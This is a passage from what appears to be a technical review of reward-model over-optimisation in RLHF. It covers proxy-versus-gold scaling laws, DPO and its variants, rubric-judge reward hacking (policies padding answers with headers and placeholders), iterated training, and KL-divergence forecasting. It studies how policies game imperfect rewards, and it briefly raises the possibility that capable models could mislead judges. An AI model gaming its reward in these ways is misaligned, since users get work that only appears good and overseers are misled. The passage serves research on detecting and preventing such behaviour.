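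The proxy reward was harder to predict than the gold reward. Under best-of-n it rises almost in proportion to d, but the curve bends slightly, and a straight line fitted poorly. When the researchers applied the gold formulas to the proxy scores, the forecasts were systematically too low at larger KL. The laws therefore do not reliably predict the gap between the two rewards, even where they predict the gold reward well.

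Single prompts don't follow the average curve either. Gao and colleagues give an example that uses a 12-million-parameter proxy and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows what best-of-n returned as n increased.

| n | Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
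| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

As n increases, the proxy reward never falls, while the gold reward rises, falls and rises again. A developer who chose n = 147 because an average curve peaks there would get the tornado response in this example, although best-of-10 had selected the sponge response.

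The best-of-n law also doesn't follow from the definitions. The earlier example with four responses violates it. In that example, the gain peaks at 0.35 with n = 5, at a true KL of 0.69 nats. A curve that followed the law and had the same peak would put the policy 0.51 below the base model at n = 1,000, but it is 2.06 below. The decline is this steep because a single very bad response suddenly becomes common. Averaging over many prompts can smooth out such jumps, since they happen at a different n for each prompt, but not if the same error affects most prompts at once.

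The law must also fail at large enough d, because the gold reward it predicts falls without limit, whereas no policy can have a mean gold reward below that of the worst possible responses.

### The size of the reward model

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. With larger proxies, the policy moved further before its gold reward peaked, and the peak was higher. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit all sizes, while β decreased as the proxy grew.

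A developer can use these trends to forecast the peak for a proxy that nobody has optimised against yet. This involves fitting the coefficients for several smaller proxies, extending the trend to the new size, and putting the resulting values into the peak formulas. The trends are only approximate, though, and small errors in β cause large errors in the predicted KL at which a reinforcement-learning run peaks.

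The trend did not hold for two proxies that Gao and colleagues trained with fewer than 3 million parameters. Both predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance, and the researchers left them out. Very small proxies may therefore be useless for forecasting how larger ones behave, even though they take little compute to test.

### The amount of preference data

Training proxies on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance, and optimising against them brought little gain. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

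The researchers compared three ways of training to check whether the small datasets had provided too few training steps, and averaged the results over proxy sizes. For reference, a proxy that gives every pair a probability of 50% has a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

| Comparisons | Passes through the data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 |

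The second and third proxies were trained for the same number of steps, but only the third improved much. Gold rewards after optimisation followed the same pattern. Training on four times as many comparisons raised them substantially, while making four passes over the same comparisons made no difference.

The exact threshold is less certain. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass it. This result contradicted others inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues suggest that it may be an artefact of their setup. They also found that α and β showed a less clear trend with the amount of data than with proxy size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias later proposed an explicit law for the amount of data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

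### Can held-out accuracy replace the experiment?

Tracing a gold curve takes far more work than testing a reward model on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore asked whether two proxies with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one was a small model trained on a lot of data and the other a large model trained on little. They plotted their proxies' loss against the gold reward at n = 1,000 and described the result as weak evidence that proxies with equal loss would hold up equally well.

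*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied reward models that read two stories and write down which is better. Some of these models write out their reasoning first, and others give only the answer. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning models agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only models did at every size tested.

The researchers then used each judge to train policies with DPO, repeatedly having the policy write pairs of stories and the judge choose the better one. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the peak ratings were 961 with the answer-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge, on a scale derived from pairwise comparisons. The rating of the policy trained with the reasoning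 judge then fell to 501 by step 460.

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as output format, so reasoning may not be the cause. Raychev and colleagues also used a different kind of reward model and a different algorithm from Gao and colleagues, so their finding doesn't refute the earlier result in its own setting. But someone choosing between two kinds of reward model cannot assume that the one with better held-out accuracy will produce the better policy.

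### The size of the policy

The evidence on policy size comes from only two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimised both against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and got similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation.

The gold rewards of the larger and smaller policies peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both, although one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. After the same number of PPO steps, the larger policy had moved less far from its base model.

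The researchers' hypothesis for explaining this treats this kind of training as reweighting the base model's responses. A larger base model imitates the human demonstrations better, so it starts from a better distribution, but this doesn't necessarily make the reweighting stronger.

If the pattern holds more generally, a developer could find the KL at which true quality peaks for a small policy and use the same KL for a large one. But two policy sizes, only five times apart, are too few to rely on. Gao and colleagues say they may have missed trends.

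### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gain, and also to over-optimise to the same degree. Its gold reward peaks at a larger KL and falls more slowly afterwards. A KL far too large for best-of-n may therefore be harmless in a PPO run, so the KL at which best-of-n peaks cannot be used directly as a limit for PPO.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward instead of against d. Early on, reinforcement learning still needs a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it later reaches a higher gold peak than best-of-n. So although best-of-n needs less KL to increase the reward, it does not necessarily produce the better final policy.

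The proxy reward is a better horizontal axis than KL for comparing methods, provided they use the same proxy. KL works better for forecasting a single method's true quality, because the fitted laws are functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence, and the proxy reward is itself hard to forecast.

Best-of-n can be very effective at small distances from the base model. OpenAI reports that best-of-64 outperformed reinforcement learning for WebGPT, perhaps partly because sampling 64 answers let the model visit many more websites. Reinforcement learning can go much further, whereas moving from 4 to 10 nats with best-of-n increases the number of responses needed per prompt from 147 to about 60,000.

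### The gold model is not a person

The most important limitation is that these curves show where a proxy departs from the gold model, which may itself depart from human judgement. The riddle is probably an example. The gold model scored the best-of-30,000 answer, a pothole, at 0.55 and the best-of-10 answer, the usual sponge, at 0.48, but most people would disagree with that ranking.

Human labels would not remove the problem entirely, because labellers also make mistakes. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to be grasping a ball. Their own design leaves out this difference between labels and intentions, which they call its main limitation.

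The proxies may also resemble the gold model more than they would resemble a person, because in this experiment they and the gold model all had the GPT-3 architecture. If a proxy and the gold model share an error, a policy that exploits it scores higher on both and appears to have improved.

In the 2023 conference version, Gao and colleagues add that the method can therefore give only a lower bound on over-optimisation. They expect the underestimate to grow as the proxy gets closer in size to the gold model. They also found that larger proxies are more robust. The largest had half as many parameters as the gold model, so some of its apparent robustness may come from sharing the gold model's errors.

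A gold model may also be reliable on ordinary responses but unreliable on optimised ones. Raychev and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter gold model agreed with 79% of the preferences inferred from Reddit votes on held-out human stories. They point out that this does not establish how well it judges stories written by an optimised policy. A modest check would be to have people compare responses from the point where the gold score peaks with responses from well beyond it. If people do not prefer the responses from the peak, the gold curve peaks in the wrong place.

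The laws also come from a single set of prompts, although Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves with WebGPT. They considered their GPT-3-series models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they advise caution in extrapolating the laws, which may break down for models that can.

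## Whether the same curve appears in other settings

Gao and colleagues measured their curves using one family of models, reward models trained separately from the policy, and a gold standard that was itself a model. Other experiments have changed each of these. Most also found that true quality rises and then falls, but some found only a plateau or no decline.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

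DPO's proxy, the implicit reward, is λ × log(policy/base), so a response scores highly if training has made it much more likely. For each comparison, let m be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. DPO minimises

log(1 + exp(−λm))

which is the Bradley–Terry loss with the implicit reward in place of a reward model's score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with two related methods. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) minimises (λm − 1)², and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) minimises max(0, 1 − λm). With λ = 0.1, IPO's loss is lowest at m = 10 and rises beyond that, while SLiC's loss reaches zero at m = 10 and stays there. DPO's loss keeps falling as m grows, from 0.31 at m = 10 to 0.13 at m = 20, and never reaches zero.

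The researchers trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used seven values of λ. Their gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts to the summaries in the dataset. With so few posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

Performance rose and then fell with all three methods. Policies with small λ did best after about a quarter of a pass through the data, or about 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse as their KL kept growing. DPO can therefore over-optimise within the first pass. Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B on dialogue data.

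Model size mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues. At a given λ, the 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from the base model than the larger ones and began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The two results may be compatible, because a DPO policy also serves as its own reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust.

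The reinforcement-learning law, d(α − β log d), fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law, did about as well. The data therefore support using the square root of KL as the horizontal axis, but they don't favour the logarithmic formula over the quadratic one. The researchers also fitted these curves to results they already had, so the good fit doesn't show that the curves can predict new results.

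Adding a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse. Length was an obvious possible cause, because DPO tends to exaggerate labellers' preference for longer answers. The correction did change the trade-off between KL and win rate, and at small KL the corrected models did worse than the standard ones.

Held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons that the implicit reward ranked correctly, did not help identify the best policies either. For DPO and SLiC, it had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among IPO models of the same size, there was no discernible relation.

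### How DPO reaches responses that nobody compared

DPO does not use a reward model to score unfamiliar responses, so the policy cannot find a reward model's errors by trial and error. But the loss depends only on the responses in the comparison data, which are a tiny share of all possible responses, so most of the policy's probabilities are left undetermined.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. Suppose the base model gives the first two responses 49% each and the third 2%. DPO's loss is lowest when m = 0, which happens whenever the policy changes the first two probabilities by the same factor. The base model meets this condition, but so does a policy that gives the first two responses 1% each and the third 98%, so DPO's loss is the same for both. That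 second policy is 3.7 nats from the base model, and it usually gives a response that nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would subtract 3.7λ from its objective, so it would beat the base model only if the reward model scored the third response highly enough.

In real DPO runs, the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected responses often both fall. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must become more likely. To see which ones, the researchers trained a small recurrent network to choose among three actions at each of three steps, which allows 27 sequences. The network first imitated three demonstrations and then learned from a single comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside that comparison. Three more DPO runs with the same λ gave noisy results, so even in this small problem the data and the loss did not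 determine which of those sequences would become common.

A fall in the preferred responses' probability does not by itself indicate a problem. If the base model has already learned to imitate the preferred responses, their average log-ratio is roughly −KL(base, policy), which has to fall as the policy moves away from the base model. The win rates also rose and then fell when the researchers plotted them against the square root of this forward KL. Developers can estimate the forward KL from held-out preferred responses, without generating any text.

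### Human judges and split preference data

The rise and fall also appears when people supply the gold reward. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against a reward model with different strengths of KL penalty, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually, its predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. This suggests that the curve is not just an artefact of using a model as the gold standard. But the evidence comes from one task and from models far weaker than today's, and a more capable policy might learn to mislead the human judges.

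In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then optimised a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed early in training but diverged at high rewards, where the reward model used for training scored the policy too highly. Larger reward models were more robust.

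People supplied the comparisons in this experiment, but a model trained on the second half of them supplied the gold scores. That model can reveal errors specific to the first half. It may miss errors that both models share, for example because labellers in both halves favoured the same superficial features. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive for this reason. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from his course on post-training, distinguishes overfitting, in which the same measure gets worse on held-out data, from over-optimisation, in which the measure itself departs from what users want. Splitting the data is better at detecting overfitting than over-optimisation. A growing gap between the two scores is also weaker evidence than a falling gold score, because the policy may still be improving.

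Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, with nearly parallel curves for policies of different sizes. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this suggests that most of the training stays close to the initial policy. There, almost any reward, good or bad, should be linear in the square root of KL, because a small step changes the mean reward in proportion to its size and the KL in proportion to the square of its size. The linear rule can describe the early part of a run, but it has no peak, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop.

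### Rewards from written criteria

Many developers now train with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each prompt. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models the judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus noise. A bias that is equal for all responses does no harm. If training increases the average bias while the true reward stays level, the gold curve plateaus. If the true reward falls while the bias grows at a faster rate, the result is over-optimisation.

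In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found clear declines. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to prompts from separate benchmarks. The table gives the stronger judge's scores, in percent, for the runs without the paper's proposed remedy.

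| Parameters | Medical, peak | Medical, mean of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, mean of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |

In the largest medical run, the gold score peaked at about step 240, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Late in the largest science run, every answer reached the length limit. The answers in both domains had become mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

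The peak in each run is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, so the table somewhat exaggerates the declines. That could explain part of the 3 to 5 points lost on medicine, but is unlikely to explain the 16 to 22 points lost on science. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the stronger judge would shift its curve without changing the curve's shape. They concede that a bias that varies with the policy's style could change the shape, and each configuration had only one run.

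In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on about 76–83% of criteria, and the strong judge agreed on about 92%. The gold score counted a criterion as met only if all three panel models agreed that it was.

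With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The quality of new gains fell throughout. The whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge newly marked as met early in medical training, and 65% later on. This share rose by about the same amount for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In the medical runs at all three sizes, the checkpoint with the highest training reward was still within 2% of the best panel score, so the panel's scores alone would have shown a plateau with barely any decline. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the 7-billion-parameter model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

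With the strong judge, neither the panel's score nor the HealthBench score fell markedly. The researchers then asked the same three panel models to compare the medical policy with its base model. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Over 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for correctness or for leaving things out.

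In this run, the choice of gold standard determined whether optimisation looked successful. A gold judge that applies the training rubric can detect the training judge's mistakes but not the rubric's omissions. The comparison without the rubric covered only the final policy and the base model, so it doesn't show whether quality rose before it fell.

The two studies found differently shaped curves with the same weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 and a different family of models, and their panel scores came from held-out prompts in the training domain. Any of these differences might explain their milder result. Neither study measured KL from the base model, so their peaks cannot be placed on Gao and colleagues' curves. The studies are also not fully independent, since most of the researchers work at Scale AI and both teams used RubricHub,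 a collection of automatically generated rubrics.

### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) simulated four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round had 6,000 PPO steps and a very weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.0001). They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

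In the first round, the mean gold reward fell below zero once the KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the base model kept a positive gold reward even at large KL. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. Improvements shrank after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained in the fourth.

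Restarting each round from the base model helped. Policies that instead continued from the previous round's policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, with mean gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Averaging the previous policy's parameters with those of its own starting point worked better than continuing, but the runs that had over-optimised most still did not recover. A better reward model therefore may not fix a policy that has already over-optimised against an earlier one.

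The KL distances also differ greatly from those in older work. The advantage of keeping all the comparisons was clearest between 50 and 200 nats, whereas OpenAI's earlier summarisation policies typically began to get worse at about 10 nats. A KL limit that suits one combination of model, task and reward may be useless for another, even if their curves have the same shape.

### The settings compared

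Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiment is the only one in the table that tested a numerical forecast against gold rewards beyond the range used to fit it. The others suggest that quality may peak, but they don't provide a tested way to calculate where.

| Setting | Gold standard | KL range or length of run | Shape found | Predicted in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n (Gao and colleagues) | 6-billion-parameter reward model | Up to about 10 nats | Peak, then decline | Yes, from 6 to 10 nats |
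| DPO, IPO and SLiC (Rafailov and colleagues) | GPT-4 win rate | One pass through the data, seven values of λ | Peak, then decline; little or none for the largest IPO model | No, curves fitted afterwards |
| Summarisation (Stiennon and colleagues) | Human labellers | Typical turning point about 10 nats | Peak, then decline | No |
| Dialogue (Bai and colleagues) | Second reward model | Reward plotted against √KL | Roughly linear rise; scores diverge at high reward | No |
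| Rubrics, weak judge (Yang and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 600 steps, KL not reported | Peak, then decline in all six runs | No |
| Rubrics, weak judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Three-model panel; HealthBench | Five passes, KL not reported | Plateau on the panel; peak and partial decline on HealthBench | No |
| Rubrics, strong judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | The same, plus judges without the rubric | Five passes, KL not reported | No marked decline with rubrics; worse than the base model without them | No |
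| First round of PPO (Wolf and colleagues) | 7-billion-parameter reward model | Beyond 200 nats | Peak, then collapse | No |
| Fourth round, restarted from the base model (Wolf and colleagues) | 7-billion-parameter reward model | Beyond 200 nats | Small over-optimisation; gold reward stays positive | No |

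## How to forecast the gain and set a divergence budget

Fitting Gao and colleagues' laws requires gold rewards from past optimisation, but a developer can also make forecasts before any training. The spread of rewards among the base model's responses limits how much any policy can gain at a given KL. A scored sample of those responses is enough to forecast the curve of the ideal optimised policy, including any downturn in gold reward. The number of comparisons used to train the proxy also limits the gain.

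### Why the gain grows at most with the square root of KL

Let r be any reward, with mean μ under the base model, and let the gain be the rise in its mean after optimisation. Suppose that the base model's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Precisely, for every number t, the logarithm of the average of exp(t(r − μ)) must be at most t²σ²/2. Statisticians call such rewards sub-Gaussian. Under this condition, Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that every policy at a KL of K from the base model satisfies

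gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The proof has three steps:

1. For any function f of the response, the policy's average of f is at most K plus the logarithm of the base model's average of exp(f). This follows from the solution of the penalised objective. With f as the reward and λ = 1, the objective equals log Z minus a KL divergence, which cannot be negative.
2. Choose f = t(r − μ) with t above zero. The policy's average of f is then t times the gain, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits the logarithm to t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
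3. This holds for every positive t, so the best choice is the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K).

With σ = 1, the limit on the gain is 1.41 at 1 nat, 2.83 at 4 nats and 5.66 at 16 nats. Doubling the possible gain takes four times as much KL. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy was produced, so no algorithm can exceed the limit, including best-of-n, for which K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

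The same argument applied to −r limits how far a reward can fall. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, its mean cannot drop by more than 4.5 at 10 nats. This limit is too loose to be reassuring, because a drop of even one standard deviation would be a serious failure.

The tail condition needs checking because most reward models can output any number. Mroueh shows that for somewhat heavier, sub-gamma tails, the limit becomes σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures how heavy the tail is. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the limit at 10 nats rises from 4.5 to 9.5.

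Mroueh also derives an upper limit on the gain in gold reward when the policy is optimised for the proxy. If the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to KL, at a rate δ, then the gold gain is at most σ√(2K) − δK′. Here σ describes the proxy's tails, and K′ is the KL of the policy that would be optimal for the gold reward at the same λ. When K′ is close to K, this has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law, d(α − βd). The decline comes from assuming that the overestimate grows. The result therefore offers a reason for the curve's shape, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate δ in advance.

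### The exact gain at the optimum

For the exact solution of the penalised objective, there is a formula for the gain itself instead of a limit. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that

gain in proxy reward = λ × [KL(policy, base) + KL(base, policy)]

This follows from rearranging the solution for the reward, which gives proxy(y) = λ log(policy(y)/base(y)) + λ log Z. Averaging this over the policy's responses gives λ KL(policy, base) + λ log Z, and averaging it over the base model's responses gives −λ KL(base, policy) + λ log Z. The gain is the first average minus the second, so log Z cancels and leaves λ times the sum of the two KLs. In the four-response example at λ = 0.5, the KLs are 2.35 and 1.15 nats, so the gain is 1.75, which matches the rise in mean proxy reward from 0.45 to 2.20.

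Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that this result disproves the idea that gain scales with √KL. It does not, as normally distributed rewards show. If the base model's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the optimised policy's rewards are also normal, with the same standard deviation and mean μ + σ²/λ. The KL is σ²/(2λ²) in both directions. The new formula therefore gives

gain = λ × 2 × σ²/(2λ²) = σ²/λ

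and the square-root limit gives

σ√(2K) = σ × √(σ²/λ²) = σ²/λ

The two agree exactly at every λ. With normal rewards, the optimal policy achieves the square-root bound, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it as one that no policy can achieve. The new formula is not linear in KL, though it may look it, because λ has to fall for KL to rise. In the normal case, λ falls in proportion to 1/√K.

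The two formulas also agree for other distributions near the base model, where almost any reward changes in proportion to √KL. The gain there is approximately the variance of the reward divided by λ, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) also derives, and the KL is approximately the variance divided by 2λ². Combining these gives a gain of σ√(2K) again, where σ is now the ordinary standard deviation.

Further from the base model, the shape depends on the distribution of rewards. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails, and the base model passes 30% of the time. A policy that always passes has a gain of 0.7 and needs a KL divergence of only log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. More KL cannot increase the gain, although √KL keeps growing. In cases like this, the new formula gives the exact gain, while √KL gives only an upper limit.

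There is also a lower limit that needs nothing but the variance. For a reward between 0 and R, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, prove that the optimal policy gains at least

(V/R) × (1 − exp(−R/λ))

where V is the variance of the base model's rewards for a prompt, averaged over prompts. In the pass-or-fail example, V is 0.21. At λ = 1 the lower limit is 0.13, and the true gain is 0.24. At λ = 0.2 the lower limit is 0.21, far below the true gain of 0.68. So the lower limit mainly shows that some gain is available, and is not a good forecast of its size.

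### Forecasting the gold curve from base-model samples

The gain formula requires the optimised policy, which does not exist before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the base model. Let w(y) = exp(proxy(y)/λ)/Z, the factor by which optimisation multiplies the probability of response y. Then for any second reward, such as the gold reward,

gain in gold reward = covariance of gold(y) and w(y) over the base model's responses

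The reason is that the policy's mean gold reward equals the base model's average of gold(y) × w(y). Since w averages 1, subtracting the base model's mean gold reward leaves a covariance. In practice the calculation amounts to reweighting a sample:

1. Draw N responses to each prompt from the base model.
2. Score every response with both the proxy and the gold reward.
3. Choose a value of λ. For each prompt, compute exp(proxy/λ) for every response, and divide by the prompt's total so that the weights add up to 1.
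4. Use these weights to average the proxy rewards and the gold rewards. These averages are the forecasts for the optimised policy. Subtracting the unweighted averages gives the gains.
5. Estimate the KL as the weighted mean proxy reward divided by λ, minus the logarithm of the unweighted mean of exp(proxy/λ).
6. Average the results over prompts, repeat steps 3 to 5 for other values of λ, and plot the gold reward against the KL.

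The same scored responses can be reused for every λ, so tracing the curve requires no further sampling. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues define their estimator, they call the reward in the weights "gold" and the other one "proxy", but to forecast over-optimisation, the proxy has to go in the weights.

Suppose a developer draws ten responses to a prompt. Three have a proxy reward of 0, three have 1 and three have 2, and the gold reward equals the proxy reward for all nine. The tenth has a proxy reward of 3 but a gold reward of 0.

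| | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL (nats) | Weight on the tenth response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0 | 10% |
| λ = 2 | 1.69 | 1.03 | 0.12 | 22% |
| λ = 1 | 2.11 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 38% |
| λ = 0.5 | 2.63 | 0.59 | 1.19 | 68% |

The forecast gold reward rises, peaks between λ = 2 and λ = 1, and then falls below its starting value. The forecast required no training, and it shows the downturn only because one of the ten responses was an example of the proxy's error.

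The forecast can also be used to tell when the gold reward could fall. As KL increases, the gold reward changes at a rate of λ × covariance(gold, proxy) / variance(proxy) per nat, with the covariance and variance measured among the optimised policy's responses. If the proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ, this rate never changes sign. The gold gain is then ρσ√(2K), where K is the KL and σ is the gold reward's standard deviation, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.6 achieves 60% of the possible gain at any KL. Noise in the proxy alone therefore need not cause over-optimisation. If the proxy is positively correlated with the gold reward, the gold reward falls only if the relation between the two changes among high-scoring responses.

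### Why average accuracy is not enough

One might hope to skip the gold curve and simply measure the proxy's error on base-model responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for rewards between −B and B. The loss from optimising the proxy instead of the gold reward is at most

exp(2B/λ)/λ × (standard deviation of the gold reward) × (root-mean-square error of the proxy)

With B = 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and an error of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.07 at λ = 2. At λ = 0.5 the formula gives a bound of 5.5, which is uninformative because two rewards in this range cannot differ by more than 2. A small average error therefore guarantees a small loss only when optimisation is mild.

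Held-out comparisons can miss some errors. Suppose labellers compare answers that used a web search only with each other, and answers written from memory only with each other. Adding any constant to the scores of all the search answers leaves every comparison in the data unchanged. The reward model can then rank every held-out pair correctly and still give search answers a large, arbitrary bonus, which optimisation will exploit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise when labellers compare helpful answers separately from refusals, or explained solutions separately from bare answers. Gold scores for both kinds of answer would reveal the bonus, provided those scores are comparable between the groups.

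### How many samples the forecast needs

In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests, the estimated proxy gain typically stabilised with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt. More responses were needed when λ was small, because most of the weight falls on a few high-scoring responses. Curves calculated from 1,000 and 10,000 responses nearly coincided over most of the KL range. With 10 or 100 responses, the estimates were systematically too low and the curves ended too early.

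The curves end early because the KL estimate cannot exceed log N, where N is the number of responses sampled per prompt. It reaches that maximum when a single response has all the weight. The maximum is 4.6 nats for 100 responses, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.2 for 10,000. A forecast close to the maximum is unreliable because it depends on one response per prompt.

A useful check is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals N when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single response has all the weight. In the example with ten responses, it is only 2.0 at λ = 0.5. For normally distributed rewards, the effective sample size is about N × exp(−2K) as long as this is well above 1, so it falls quickly:

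| KL (nats) | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 1,353 |
| 2 | 18 | 183 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 4 | About 1 | 3.4 |

Rewards that level off near the top need fewer samples than this, and averaging over many prompts also reduces the noise. But the table suggests forecasts beyond about 3 or 4 nats need checking, even when the estimated proxy gain looks smooth.

The gold forecast needs more care than the proxy forecast because it also depends on whether the sample includes the responses on which the proxy is badly wrong. An error that occurs once in 100,000 responses has a 90% chance of being absent from 10,000 samples. The forecast then shows no downturn, even if optimising the policy would cause one. Missing such errors is more damaging when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

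Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested their estimator only on the reward being optimised, not on a separate gold score. Aouad and colleagues applied the same weights to gold scores, using 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. Neither group trained a policy, so neither checked a forecast downturn against an actual training run.

### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO against the limit

The same calculation with only the proxy reward gives the highest proxy gain any policy can reach at each KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three methods with this limit on two tasks. They optimised Zephyr-7B for safety on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for summarisation on Reddit posts. They estimated each limit from 10,000 base-model responses per prompt, and tried 13 settings each for PPO and GRPO on safety and 15 each on summarisation. The table gives each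 method's largest gain within the KL range covered by the limit, which extends to 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summarisation.

| | Safety: gain | Share of limit | Summarisation: gain | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

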